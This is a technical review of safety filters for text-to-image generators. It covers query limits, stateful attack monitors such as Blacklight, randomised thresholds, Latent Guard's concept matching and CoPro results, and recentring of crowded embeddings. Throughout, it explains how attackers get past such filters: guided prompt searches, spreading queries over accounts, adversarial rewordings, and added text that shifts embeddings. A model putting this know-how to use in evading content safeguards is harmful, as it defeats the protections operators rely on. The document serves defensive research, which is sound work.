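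The word list was the easiest filter to pass, taking about two queries. Yang and colleagues conclude that filters with more parameters are more robust. The largest filter, the text classifier, had the lowest bypass rate of the six, at 79 percent, but it took fewer queries to pass than the smallest trained filter. With so few filters of such different kinds, we can't separate the effect of size from the effects of training and design.

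### Limiting queries

An operator can limit the number of prompts an account may send, or close accounts that the filter blocks too often. *Multimodal Prompt Decoupling Attack on the Safety Filters in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) notes that some image services close accounts after frequent violations, which forces attackers to make fewer attempts.

A limit of 100 prompts on the same subject would stop most brute-force searches that need about 1,000 prompts, but few guided searches that need 10 or 25. A much lower limit would also catch ordinary users. Suppose a filter has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and the operator closes an account after ten blocked prompts. A harmless user who sends 200 prompts would get ten false alarms on average, so the rule would close more than half of such accounts (assuming the false alarms are independent). A guided search against Stable Diffusion's checker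 would often finish before its tenth block.

Limits also don't stop people from reusing prompts that others have already found. When Yang and colleagues resent successful prompts, the filters that examined only text accepted all of them, and so did DALL-E 2. Prompts found with one account can therefore be used by many others until the operator updates the filter. Operators could also make each answer less informative, an approach discussed later with filters that compare prompts with sets of examples.

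When Yang and colleagues added a second check that blocked every prompt with a non-English word, the average search took only about three more queries and the bypass rate fell by 3.75 percent. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, a 2026 paper, considers an attacker who sees just one safe-or-unsafe answer from a stack of filters.

### Watching the sequence of requests

A search also produces many similar queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting attacks by looking for this similarity. Their system, built for image classifiers, stores each account's recent queries and measures the average distance from a new query to its nearest neighbours among them. If that distance is too small, the operator closes the account. The attacker then needs enough accounts to finish the search, each of which might require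 a new phone number or credit card.

They set their system to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary images sent in random order, and acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. Their system can't detect an attack prepared entirely offline, because there are no queries to observe.

An attacker can also spread a search over several accounts so that no single history looks suspicious. *Blacklight* (2020) criticizes Chen and colleagues' system for this weakness and presents a monitor that compares compact fingerprints of queries pooled from all accounts. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as zero. Its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for the monitor's daily reset each time would need about three years to finish. Later work, such as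 *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), was less encouraging.

These monitors have the same weakness as the filters because they also use a pairwise rule. They compare each new query with stored past queries, rather than with forbidden concepts, and act if any similarity passes a threshold. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) showed in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that an attacker can evade Blacklight with queries that are similar in the intended sense but dissimilar under its fast approximation.

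Lee and colleagues' own system adds a second test, which checks the classifier's outputs for a pattern over time. Attackers leave this pattern because they choose each query in response to earlier answers. The test helps separate their queries from ordinary inputs that also resemble each other, such as frames from a security camera. With both tests, the system detected up to 100 percent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 6 percent, compared with 42 percent for an earlier monitor.

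All of these results come from image classifiers, and there are two reasons to expect worse results with prompts. Some attacks on image classifiers need tens of thousands of similar queries, while SneakyPrompt typically needs a few dozen at most, which leaves far fewer to detect. Honest users of an image service also send long runs of similar prompts, choosing each one in response to the last picture, so a pattern that distinguishes attackers from a security camera may not distinguish them from users trying to get the lighting right.

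The evidence from image generation is modest. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) studies attacks that spread a forbidden request over several turns of a conversation. The most effective defence the researchers tried was a check on the complete request, as the system reconstructs it from the conversation. It reduced the attack success rate by 7.4 percent on one set of prompts and made attackers use more queries.

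### Randomised decisions

Halving relies on consistent answers, so an operator might make the answers near the boundary unpredictable. Suppose the filter picks a new τ between 0.27 and 0.33 for every request, with all values equally likely. A cat prompt that scores 0.29 now passes two times in three, and a searcher can no longer find a precise edge with ten queries. But someone who sends the same prompt three times has a 96 percent chance of getting it through at least once. The harmless cat-basket prompt, which also scores 0.29, is rejected a third of the time, and its author has no way to find out why.

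The operator could instead derive τ from the text of the prompt and a secret key, so that repeating a prompt always gives the same result. But someone searching for a way past the filter would still get a new draw of τ with each rewording.

SneakyPrompt offers some accidental evidence about randomized filters, because Stable Diffusion's random noise makes a picture-based check partly random. When Yang and colleagues reused prompts that had passed Stable Diffusion's built-in checker once, 69 percent passed again. Randomness therefore stopped about three in ten, which is useful against shared prompts. But if every prompt had the same independent chance of passing, about 91 percent would pass within two attempts.

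Randomness might defeat a patient search, but Lowd and Meek listed noisy classifiers as an open problem in 2005. The better evidence is for randomness inside the monitor, which Lee and colleagues used to hide how their system measures similarity. Their monitor withstood an attack that probes such systems and adapts to them, but this test was also on image classifiers.

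## Training the comparison: Latent Guard, 2024

Query limits, monitors and random thresholds make a search harder, but they don't change the filter's comparison. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tried to improve the comparison with a filter called Latent Guard. It keeps the pairwise rule, but passes CLIP's embeddings through a small network trained for the purpose before comparing them.

Latent Guard is designed to recognise a banned concept in any wording while keeping an advantage of word lists: the operator can ban something new by adding an entry. An ordinary classifier that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe would need new training to ban something new, such as pictures of a newly elected president.

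### One embedding per concept

Raw CLIP squeezes the whole prompt into one vector before any comparison, which is why unrelated words dilute the score. Latent Guard does the squeezing separately for each concept:

1. The text encoder produces a vector for every token of the prompt and of the concept. Training leaves the encoder unchanged.
2. A trained layer gives each prompt token a relevance score. The score is the dot product of a transformed version of the token's vector and a transformed version of the concept's, divided by √d, where d is the length of the transformed vectors (128 here).
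3. The layer turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with score s gets a weight proportional to eˢ.
4. It averages the token vectors, after a third transformation, using these weights. Sixteen copies of steps 2 to 4 run in parallel, and a final transformation merges their results into one embedding.
5. The filter compares this embedding with the concept's own embedding, which the operator can compute in advance and store.

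This is cross-attention, which Stable Diffusion also uses to connect text to the picture. A prompt now has a separate embedding for each concept on the list instead of a single embedding, so a list of 578 concepts gives it 578 embeddings. Each is weighted towards the words that matter for its concept.

The toy model of dilution shows how much the weighting could help. In that model every word counted equally, and an n-word prompt containing "cat" once scored 1/√n. Suppose now that "cat" gets a relevance score higher than every other word's by s. Its weight is then eˢ times theirs, and the cosine becomes

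S = eˢ / √(e²ˢ + n − 1).

With s = 0, the score is 1/√n, as before. With s = 3, a 12-word prompt scores 0.987 instead of 0.289, and a prompt would need more than 4,000 words to fall below a threshold of 0.30. Stable Diffusion's encoder accepts at most 77 tokens.

This depends on the layer giving a high relevance score to the words that refer to the cat. If the user describes the animal without naming it and the layer gives every word the same score, s is zero and the full dilution returns.

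The weighting can also make false alarms worse. In "an empty cat basket beside a fireplace", the layer may put most of the weight on "cat", although the picture would contain no cat. Liu and colleagues stress that they trained Latent Guard to find concepts in prompts, not to judge directly whether a prompt is safe. That may help explain why it raised extra false alarms on Li and colleagues' harmless prompts that resembled forbidden requests.

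### Learning from pairs of sentences

A language model generated the training data. For each concept, it wrote captions of at most 20 words that contained it, then rewrote each caption to remove the unsafe content and, ideally, change nothing else. If "cat" were the concept, a pair might be "a cat asleep on a pile of newspapers" and "a child asleep on a pile of newspapers".

Training is contrastive, like CLIP's, but it compares texts with texts. Each step takes 64 different concepts with one pair of sentences each. For a given concept, one sentence is the match, namely its own unsafe caption. The other 63 unsafe captions and all 64 safe ones are non-matches, 127 in total. In its usual form, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

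L = −log [ exp(S⁺/T) / (exp(S⁺/T) + Σ exp(S⁻/T)) ],

where S⁺ is the concept's similarity to the match, the sum runs over its similarities S⁻ to the 127 non-matches, and T is a constant. L falls when the match moves closer to the concept or a non-match moves away.

Most of the non-matches are easy to recognize, since a caption about something else has little in common with "cat". The safe partner is hard because it shares almost every word with the match, so the network can separate the two only by relying on the word that differs.

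The trained layer has 1.3 million parameters, compared with 63 million in CLIP's text encoder. Training took 1,000 steps, or about half an hour on one consumer graphics card. An operator has to repeat the training after changing the text encoder, but not after editing the list of forbidden concepts.

### The test on CoPro

To train and test the filter, Liu and colleagues built CoPro (Concepts and Prompts), a collection of 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts. They used 578 of the concepts for training and kept the other 145 to test the filter on concepts absent from its training data. Each test set combines safe captions with unsafe prompts that name the concept (*explicit*), use a synonym chosen by a language model (*synonym*) or replace the name with optimised text (*adversarial*).

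Latent Guard was trained only on explicit prompts. The table gives accuracy as well as AUC because a blocklist produces no score, so its AUC can't be calculated. Accuracy is the share of all prompts, safe and unsafe, that the filter classifies correctly. Every row uses the 578 concepts from training except the one marked "new concepts".

| Filter | Measure | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
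| Raw CLIP | AUC | 0.697 | 0.587 | 0.504 |
| Latent Guard | AUC | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Latent Guard, new concepts | AUC | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Keyword blocklist | Accuracy | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.587 |
| Language model | Accuracy | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.867 |
| Latent Guard | Accuracy | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.829 |

Half of the prompts in each test set are unsafe, and the safe half is the same in every set, so any change in a filter's accuracy between sets comes from the unsafe half. When synonyms replaced the names, the blocklist missed 51 more of every 100 unsafe prompts, while Latent Guard, with its threshold unchanged, missed 8 more.

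The blocklist did poorly even on explicit prompts, with an accuracy of 0.805. If it caught all of them, it also blocked 39 percent of the safe captions. It searched for its 578 terms anywhere in the text, even inside other words, as when "cat" matches "vacation", so there were many chances for false matches. With the shorter list of 145 new concepts, its accuracy on explicit prompts was 0.895, compared with 0.867 for Latent Guard, so a word list is still hard to improve on when people use the listed words.

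CoPro is still in use. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) uses 10,000 CoPro prompts to test a safeguard inside the generator, and *SPOT* (2026) draws on a later version of the dataset that pairs prompts with images.

### The price of a language model

The language model in the table had 7 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues simply asked it whether each prompt was unsafe. It did better than Latent Guard on the adversarial prompts, and its detection rate was 24 percentage points higher on those than on explicit prompts. It probably flagged more of them because the optimised text looked odd.

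The large model took 0.383 seconds per prompt. Latent Guard took about one millisecond to compare a prompt with all 578 concepts, and 35 milliseconds in the slowest setting tried, with lists of up to 3,000. Stable Diffusion needs seconds to make a picture, so an extra third of a second is a noticeable delay but hardly a prohibitive one. The memory and hardware needed for a second large model probably matter more to an operator.

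Latent Guard isn't the only fast alternative. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve prompt checkers, though not Latent Guard. A small text classifier reached an accuracy of 0.853 in 17 milliseconds per prompt, while GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, reached 0.854. Latent Guard's editable list is a better argument for using it than its speed.

### Which part of the training matters

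Liu and colleagues retrained the filter with one component missing at a time. Without the safe sentences, which differ from the forbidden ones only in the forbidden part, its AUC was 0.922 on explicit prompts, 0.607 on synonyms and 0.587 on adversarial prompts. The synonym result is barely above raw CLIP's 0.587, so nearly all of the gain on synonyms disappears when the safe sentences are left out of training.

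Removing the cross-attention did less damage, lowering the AUC from 0.914 to 0.908 on synonyms and from 0.908 to 0.818 on adversarial prompts. Weighting the words seems to help most when the replacement text is strange. More attention heads also made the filter better at identifying the concept responsible, which an operator can use when reviewing a blocked prompt. The closest concept was the right one for 87 percent of unsafe prompts with one head and 93 percent with 16.

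The network doesn't need many concepts to learn from. With 75 instead of 578, it still had an AUC of 0.845 on synonyms.

These figures may partly reflect the tone of the safe captions, though. According to their supplement, Liu and colleagues asked the language model for "a very positive statement" when generating the safe sentences, so the safe captions may be more cheerful than ordinary prompts in both the training and test data. A network could then score well on CoPro partly by recognising the cheerful tone, whether the test used trained concepts, new ones, synonyms or garbled text. Testing on harmless prompts from another source would be the best way to judge how much this matters.

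### Results outside CoPro

Liu and colleagues ran two such tests. On Unsafe Diffusion, an existing collection of safe and unsafe prompts, Latent Guard's AUC was 0.873 and its accuracy 0.794. The other test combined the unsafe prompts from a collection called I2P with ordinary photo captions, and there the AUC was 0.749 and the accuracy 0.701. Both results are clearly worse than those on CoPro. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the threshold on each dataset, which an operator can't do for future prompts.

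A plain safe-or-unsafe classifier, trained on the same CoPro sentences with the same architecture, was less accurate on both datasets (0.737 and 0.654). Comparing prompts with a list of forbidden concepts seems to carry over to unfamiliar prompts better than classifying them directly.

Some of the apparent errors on I2P are probably errors in its labels. People who relabeled the collection for Jin and colleagues classed 36.3 percent of its supposedly harmful prompts as safe or irrelevant to image safety. If a filter scored those prompts exactly like harmless captions, an overall AUC of 0.749 would correspond to about 0.89 on the remaining prompts. This reading is optimistic, and it can't explain away a later poor result.

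Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, tested Latent Guard against their own detector, which works inside the generator. On 647 unsafe prompts from I2P and as many harmless captions, Latent Guard's AUC was 0.669. Catching 95 percent of the unsafe prompts would have meant blocking 86 percent of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service had an AUC of 0.889 on the same prompts, so bad labels, which would hurt every filter in the test, probably don't fully explain Latent Guard's low score.

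Yang, Shi and colleagues also tested adversarial prompts from several published attack methods, and Latent Guard's AUC was slightly higher, at 0.705. So it did poorly here whether or not the request was disguised. Three of the methods also appear in Liu and colleagues' supplement, which allows a rough comparison. Against these three, Latent Guard's AUC was 0.955, 0.887 and 0.881 on CoPro sentences, but 0.786, 0.695 and 0.796 in the tests by Yang, Shi and colleagues. Since the attack methods were roughly the same, most of the difference must come from the original prompts and the harmless captions. This fits the suspicion that CoPro's safe sentences are unusually easy to recognise.

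Latent Guard looks much better in one of Liu and colleagues' own tests, in which they generated images from the outside prompts and substituted a blank picture for each prompt the filter blocked. Image classifiers flagged only 2.9 percent of the results for Unsafe Diffusion and 6.6 percent for I2P, compared with 47 and 36 percent without a filter. But a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored zero, so these numbers mean little without the matching false-alarm rates.

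### What "adversarial" means here

The SneakyPrompt experiments were adaptive, but CoPro's adversarial prompts are a fixed test because the procedure that generated them did not use Latent Guard's score. The procedure replaced the concept's name with text chosen to keep the whole prompt's embedding close to the original's in the text encoder's space.

The test is also fairly easy, because Latent Guard works from the output of that same encoder. If the replacement left the output exactly unchanged, every score computed from it would stay the same, and the filter would do as well as it does on explicit prompts. Someone attacking Latent Guard would instead want text that lowers its scores as far as possible while the picture still shows a cat. An AUC of 0.908 on the replacements tested is weak evidence of how well the filter would detect such text.

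By the same reasoning, raw CLIP's AUC should have stayed at 0.697 if the embeddings hadn't moved, but it fell to 0.504. Liu and colleagues don't explain the fall, though the geometry and some later measurements suggest a cause.

If safe and unsafe scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.697 means that their averages were only 0.73 standard deviations apart to begin with. A modest drop in the unsafe scores closes that gap.

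A reworded prompt can also stay close to the original and still get a different score. If the new embedding has a cosine of 0.95 with the old one, the angle between them is 18 degrees, and a cat prompt that scored 0.34 can then score anything from 0.03 to 0.62, depending on the direction of the change. A change in a random direction would affect the score very little, but the procedure excluded the words closest in meaning to the concept, so its changes probably tended to lead away from the concept.

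In the supplement, raw CLIP's AUC was 0.266, 0.361 and 0.145 on prompts from the three other attack methods. The last figure means that an unsafe prompt scored lower than a safe one in about 86 percent of pairs. If the attacks only hid the concept, unsafe prompts should score like safe ones, giving an AUC of 0.5. The much lower AUCs suggest that the replacement text itself reduces the similarity.

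Measurements in *SafeGuider* fit this explanation. The paper compared groups of prompts by the vector at the end of the text, using a statistic that is zero when two groups have the same distribution. The statistic was 0.496 between harmless prompts and unsafe ones in natural language, and 0.993 between harmless prompts and prompts containing optimised text. That text came from the method that Liu and colleagues adapted for CoPro. Garbled prompts seem to occupy a separate region, far from ordinary sentences and plausibly far from the names of concepts too. Raw cosine similarity would then give them low scores, even though their strangeness is itself a warning sign.

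Garbled wording may make adversarial prompts easier for Latent Guard to detect. Training pushed ordinary, cheerful sentences away from every concept, and garbled text resembles those sentences even less than a plain unsafe prompt does. If this explains the filter's high AUC, it is partly detecting odd text, and a fluent rewording would be harder for it to catch than the adversarial column suggests. The synonym results are reassuring, but each of those prompts replaces only one term.

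The rewordings preserved the content very well. Image classifiers flagged 23 percent of the pictures from explicit prompts, 22 percent of those from synonym prompts, and 22 percent of those from adversarial prompts. These shares are low, and CoPro labels a prompt unsafe because of its text, even if an image classifier would accept the resulting picture. Many of its "unsafe" prompts yield such pictures, so a prompt that Latent Guard misses is not necessarily a successful attack.

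This evidence does not show how well an attack adapted to Latent Guard would work. Liu and colleagues released the trained weights for research and warned that malicious users could exploit them to design such attacks. They also recommended running a word list before the filter and an image check after it. *AEIOU* (2024) includes an adaptive test of the different defence it presents. Its researchers adapted two known attacks to that defence, one with access to its internals and one without, and checked whether the resulting images were still unsafe.

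### The cost of a long list

Latent Guard can check hundreds of concepts in a millisecond, so computing time is no reason to keep the list short. False alarms are, because they add up. If a single comparison raises a false alarm with probability α, and the comparisons are independent, a list of n concepts blocks a harmless prompt with probability

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

Take α = 0.1 percent, which sounds strict. With 578 concepts, the filter blocks 44 percent of harmless prompts.

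Real comparisons aren't independent, because a list contains many related terms. A prompt that comes close to "cat" will often come close to "kitten" as well, and the two false alarms then block only one prompt. The share of harmless prompts blocked can therefore range from 0.1 percent, if all the false alarms fall on the same prompts, to 57.8 percent, if no two ever fall on the same one. Finding the figure for a given list requires testing it on real harmless prompts and counting how many are blocked.

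As the list grows, the designer has to raise τ to keep the total false-alarm rate down. Suppose harmless prompts' scores for each concept are normally distributed with mean 0.15 and standard deviation 0.04, and the operator accepts a total false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The last column shows how far the embedding of the cat prompt, which scores 0.34, has to turn directly away from "cat" to get past the filter.

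| Concepts on the list | Threshold τ | Turn needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.243 | 5.8° |
| 10 | 0.274 | 4.0° |
| 58 | 0.293 | 2.8° |
| 578 | 0.316 | 1.5° |
| 3,000 | 0.330 | 0.6° |

A filter with a list of ten concepts would block the reworded prompt that scored 0.29, but the same filter with a list of 58 would let it through, even though the entry for "cat" is unchanged. Prompts about cats can evade the filter more easily because it also checks for hundreds of other concepts.

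These numbers are illustrative, and Latent Guard's training separates safe and unsafe scores more widely than in this example. Training doesn't remove the effect, though, because the filter still acts on the largest of n scores. Overlap between the concepts would reduce it. Separate thresholds for each concept, as in Stable Diffusion's checker, would let the operator be stricter where harmless scores are low, but the operator would still have to divide the total number of acceptable false alarms among the concepts.

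A shorter concept list lowers the threshold, but Liu and colleagues found that it also lowers accuracy. With half of the 578 concepts, accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion fell from 0.794 to 0.600, and with a tenth it was 0.548. On the I2P test, accuracy fell from 0.701 to 0.561. In the table above, cutting the list to a tenth lowers τ only slightly, from 0.316 to 0.293. On this evidence, the lost concepts matter much more than the slightly lower threshold.

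The drop may be partly an artefact of the threshold. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they retuned it for each shortened list. With fewer concepts, the largest score goes down for both safe and unsafe prompts, so a threshold chosen for the full list would be too high and the filter would miss more unsafe prompts than necessary. AUC figures for the shortened lists would have separated this effect from the loss of coverage.

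In the paper's supplement, cutting the concept list to a tenth lowered accuracy on CoPro's explicit prompts from 0.868 to 0.810 for concepts the network had trained on, and from 0.867 to 0.620 for new concepts. Apparently, an entry the network trained on also covers similar concepts, while a new entry covers little beyond itself. An operator who wants to ban a new subject should therefore expect to add many entries to the list, each bringing some false alarms.

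Two later designs avoid listing concepts one by one. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) presents a detector that learns what harmless prompts look like and treats outliers as harmful, so it may misclassify unusual but innocent requests. Zhang and colleagues' design compares the prompt with whole sets of examples.

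## Why similarity scores crowd together, and recentring them, 2025

Latent Guard needed a trained network to improve CLIP's comparison, but an operator can correct one fault of raw embeddings without training. Many encoders produce embeddings that all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated texts score as fairly similar. The differences that matter to a filter then take up only a small part of the similarity scale.

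### How close unrelated texts are

In *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this crowding in five encoders. They were studying chatbot filters, so they used encoders that compare texts with texts, not CLIP. The average similarity between randomly paired Wikipedia entries ranged from 0.36 to 0.81 across the encoders. It would be about zero if an encoder spread texts evenly in all directions.

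In a follow-up paper, *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) averaged the embeddings of 100,000 sentences in each of 38 encoders. The length of the average is near 0 if the embeddings point in all directions and 1 if they all point the same way. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.86, though the researchers had deliberately added encoders with high values. In one encoder, the average over ten languages pointed within about 13 degrees of the average for English alone, so the shared direction seems to come mostly from the encoder, not the language.

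Similarity scores crowd together partly because embeddings start out close together, before any training. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that an image network with random weights gave pairs of pictures an average similarity of 0.99. They proved that a common type of layer with random weights usually reduces the angle between two inputs, so a deep stack of layers squeezes all the embeddings into a narrow cone. Training only partly spreads them out again.

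### What the shared direction does to the score

Let m be the shared direction, a vector of length 1. Suppose every embedding has the same component a along m. Since embeddings have length 1, Pythagoras's theorem gives the rest of the embedding a length of √(1 − a²), so

f(p) = a m + √(1 − a²) u(p),

where u(p) has length 1 and is at right angles to m. The dot product of a prompt and a concept then has two parts:

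S(p, c) = a² + (1 − a²) r,

where r is the cosine similarity of u(p) and u(c). The first part is the same for every pair of texts, and only r depends on what the two texts are about.

With a = 0.8, the score is 0.64 + 0.36r, so a difference of 0.10 in r changes the score by only 0.036. The threshold of 0.30 in the earlier examples, which assumed an encoder without much crowding, would block almost every prompt. If harmless prompts have an r of about 0.15 and the cat prompt has 0.34, their scores are 0.694 and 0.762, and τ has to fall in the narrow range between them.

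The formula also makes sense of the measurements. Because m is the direction of the average text, r averages zero over random pairs, and their average score is a². Liang, Sun and colleagues also compared each Wikipedia entry with a simplified version of itself. Solving for r gives the last column:

| Encoder | Random pairs | Entry and simplified version | a | r for the simplified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
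| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The encoders give random pairs very different similarity scores, but once the shared part is removed, they give nearly the same similarity score to an entry and its simplified version.

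### When crowding matters

If a were the same for every text, crowding would do no harm by itself. The score would still rise with r, so the prompts would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change. The designer would only have to convert τ. For example, a threshold of 0.30 on r would become 0.748 on the crowded score, and the filter would block the same prompts.

However, the conversion is easy to get wrong. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, applied a threshold of 0.8 to the same 1,379 pairs of sentences with six encoders. One encoder put 17.5 percent of the pairs above the threshold and another put 84.5 percent, although all six agreed about equally well with human rankings of the pairs. An operator who changes the encoder but keeps the old τ could therefore block nearly everything or almost nothing.

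Such failures can also be hard to notice. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) describes safety classifiers whose AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to chance level after their embeddings drifted. Their average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

The more serious problem is that a varies from text to text. If the prompt's component is a₁ and the concept's is a₂, the score becomes

S(p, c) = a₁a₂ + √((1 − a₁²)(1 − a₂²)) r.

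Suppose the cat prompt has r = 0.34 and the filter's threshold is 0.748. When both components along the shared direction are 0.8, the prompt scores 0.762 and the filter blocks it. If the prompt's component falls to 0.76, the score drops to 0.741 and the filter accepts it, although r hasn't changed. This small change along the shared direction outweighs the part of the score that concerns cats. Liang, Sun and colleagues found that text unrelated to the request can shift scores in this way for almost any input.

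### The same crowding in CLIP

CLIP's text embeddings also crowd together. Liang, Zhang and colleagues embedded 5,000 captions and their pictures, and found an average similarity of 0.51 between captions and 0.47 between pictures, so *a* is about 0.71 for text.

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined CLIP's embeddings before they are scaled to length 1. The mean of the caption embeddings was 1.03 times as far from the origin as a typical caption was from that mean. For pictures, the ratio was 0.94. These ratios imply an average similarity of 1.03²/(1 + 1.03²) = 0.51 between captions and 0.94²/(1 + 0.94²) = 0.47 between pictures, the same as the direct measurements.

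Other studies give different figures. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) puts the average at about 0.3 for captions from the same collection, possibly because it used a different version of CLIP. Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024), in *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, found about 0.75 between the names of unrelated things, such as "airplane" and "cat". They put every name into the same short sentence, which must have raised the similarity. A designer therefore has to measure *a* on prompts like those the filter will receive.

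In CLIP, a also varies systematically. Levi and Gilboa found that captions of common scenes lie closer to the average than unusual ones do. Other things being equal, an unusually worded prompt would then score lower on every forbidden concept at once. This may partly explain why raw CLIP gave garbled unsafe prompts lower scores than safe ones in the Latent Guard tests. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) describes a test that paired captions of different lengths with a single picture of random noise, and CLIP's score changed with the length of the caption.

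Pictures and texts also crowd around different directions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the two averages, known as the modality gap, at 0.82. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports gaps of 0.77 to 1.13 in six encoders, including newer ones.

The gap helps explain the strangely low thresholds in Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which compares pictures with texts. The average similarity between a random picture and a random caption follows from the three numbers above:

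(0.51 + 0.47 − 0.82²)/2 = 0.15.

Goodge and colleagues found that a picture and its correct label typically score about 0.25. The checker's thresholds of 0.18 to 0.22 lie between the two values. The figures come from different versions of CLIP, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the checker has a band about 0.10 wide for separating forbidden pictures from others.

### Recentring

Liang, Sun and colleagues propose a correction that they call renormalization:

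1. Embed a large, varied collection of texts and take the average of the embeddings.
2. Subtract that average from the embedding of every prompt and every concept.
3. Scale each result back to length 1.

Recentring takes little computation, since the average stabilises after about 100 texts. In the example with a = 0.8, it turns the score into r, so the designer can use the whole scale. It also undoes most of the shift along the shared direction. The prompt whose component had fallen to 0.76 scores 0.339 after recentring, just below its original r of 0.34, so a threshold of 0.30 blocks it. Ren and colleagues prefer a variant that removes each embedding's entire component along m, which gives exactly r.

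To test the correction, Liang, Sun and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to recognise harmful requests and harmful answers from their sentence-t5-base embeddings. Adding unrelated text lowered the classifiers' AUC to near chance. Recentring restored much or all of the lost AUC and also raised the AUC on unaltered text.

This was a fixed test, though. The researchers had found the added text by searching the uncorrected encoder, largely for movement along the shared direction, which recentring suppresses. An adaptive test would look for changes in r instead.

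Standardising, a stronger correction that also divides each coordinate by its usual spread, gave little protection and sometimes lowered the AUC. Liang, Sun and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary texts vary little along the shared direction, so dividing by that small spread magnifies any unusual movement along it. Ren and colleagues found that whitening, a related method that evens out the spread in every direction, lowered average performance on ordinary language tasks in all five encoders tested, by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

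Their own variant of recentring had much smaller effects on the same five encoders, from a loss of 0.05 points to a gain of 0.69. Across all 38 encoders, it clearly improved classification in 29 and clearly harmed it in none. For search, it produced clear gains in 22 encoders and clear losses in four. One of those four was sentence-t5-base, the encoder used in the robustness test. An operator who uses the same embeddings for search and filtering may therefore want to recentre only the copy used for filtering.

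How much recentring helps CLIP depends heavily on the task. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) subtracted separate averages from texts and pictures and improved a standard search score by up to 26 percentage points. Their searches covered texts and pictures together, where the gap can put an irrelevant text above the right picture. A filter that compares only prompts with concepts, or only pictures with concepts, doesn't have that problem, so recentring is unlikely to improve it as much. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), centring changed CLIP's accuracy at classifying pictures by −4.2 to +15.3 percentage points, depending on the pictures and the wording of the labels.

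The most relevant correction for a checker on finished pictures comes from Goodge and colleagues, who noticed that some pictures score higher than others with texts in general, and that this causes errors. *Hide and Seek* (2026) splits the score into the similarity we want, a constant, a term that depends only on the concept, and a term that depends only on the picture. Separate thresholds for each concept, as in Stable Diffusion's checker, can compensate for the constant and the concept term but not for the picture term.

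Goodge and colleagues corrected for this crowding by also measuring how similar each picture was to unrelated words, and comparing the result with that for ordinary pictures of the known classes. They tested the method on spotting pictures outside those classes, not on forbidden content. The AUC rose from 0.826 to 0.894 on one dataset and from 0.813 to 0.911 on another.

### What recentring cannot repair

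Recentring spreads the scores out again, but r still measures how alike two texts are, not whether a prompt asks for something forbidden. "An empty cat basket beside a fireplace" shares a word and a setting with many requests for cats, so it will still resemble them after recentring. Recentring doesn't remove dilution either, because dilution occurred in the toy model, which had no shared direction to remove.

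Some texts also score alike because the encoder captures little of the difference between them. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) describes a test that reversed the relation in captions, the kind of change that turns "a cat under a table" into "a table under a cat". In the last layer of CLIP's text encoder, the similarity between the original and reversed captions averaged 0.992. Even if a shared direction accounted for half of that similarity, removing that direction would leave a similarity of 0.984.

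Long descriptions cause a similar problem. In *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026), detailed captions of different pictures had similarities of 0.93 to 0.97 in a version of CLIP for long texts, because the captions recombined the same elements. If the encoder doesn't capture the difference between two texts, subtracting an average from their embeddings can't add it.

### From chat filters to image prompts

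The decomposition also applies to image prompts, because it holds for any encoder whose embeddings share a direction, and the measurements show that CLIP's do. The recommended steps are the same: measuring the average embedding on realistic prompts, recentring the prompts and concepts together, and then choosing a new τ.

The robustness results carry over less well to pairwise filters. Liang, Sun and colleagues tested trained classifiers on chat text, while a pairwise filter applies a threshold to a similarity score. Some of the text that misled their classifiers worked by raising *a*. In a pairwise filter, raising *a* would usually raise the scores and block more prompts, so the same text could cause false alarms instead of misses. The image generator also receives any added words, which may change the picture.

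## Comparing a prompt with sets of examples, 2026

Recentring makes similarity scores easier to tell apart, but a pairwise filter still acts only on the highest score. In *Disciplined Diffusion* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the filter's main weakness, because someone who rewords a forbidden prompt only has to get that one score just below τ. They propose comparing the prompt with many stored prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and judging which group it resembles. They argue that a reworded prompt may fall below τ for every forbidden concept but is unlikely to resemble the harmless prompts as a group.

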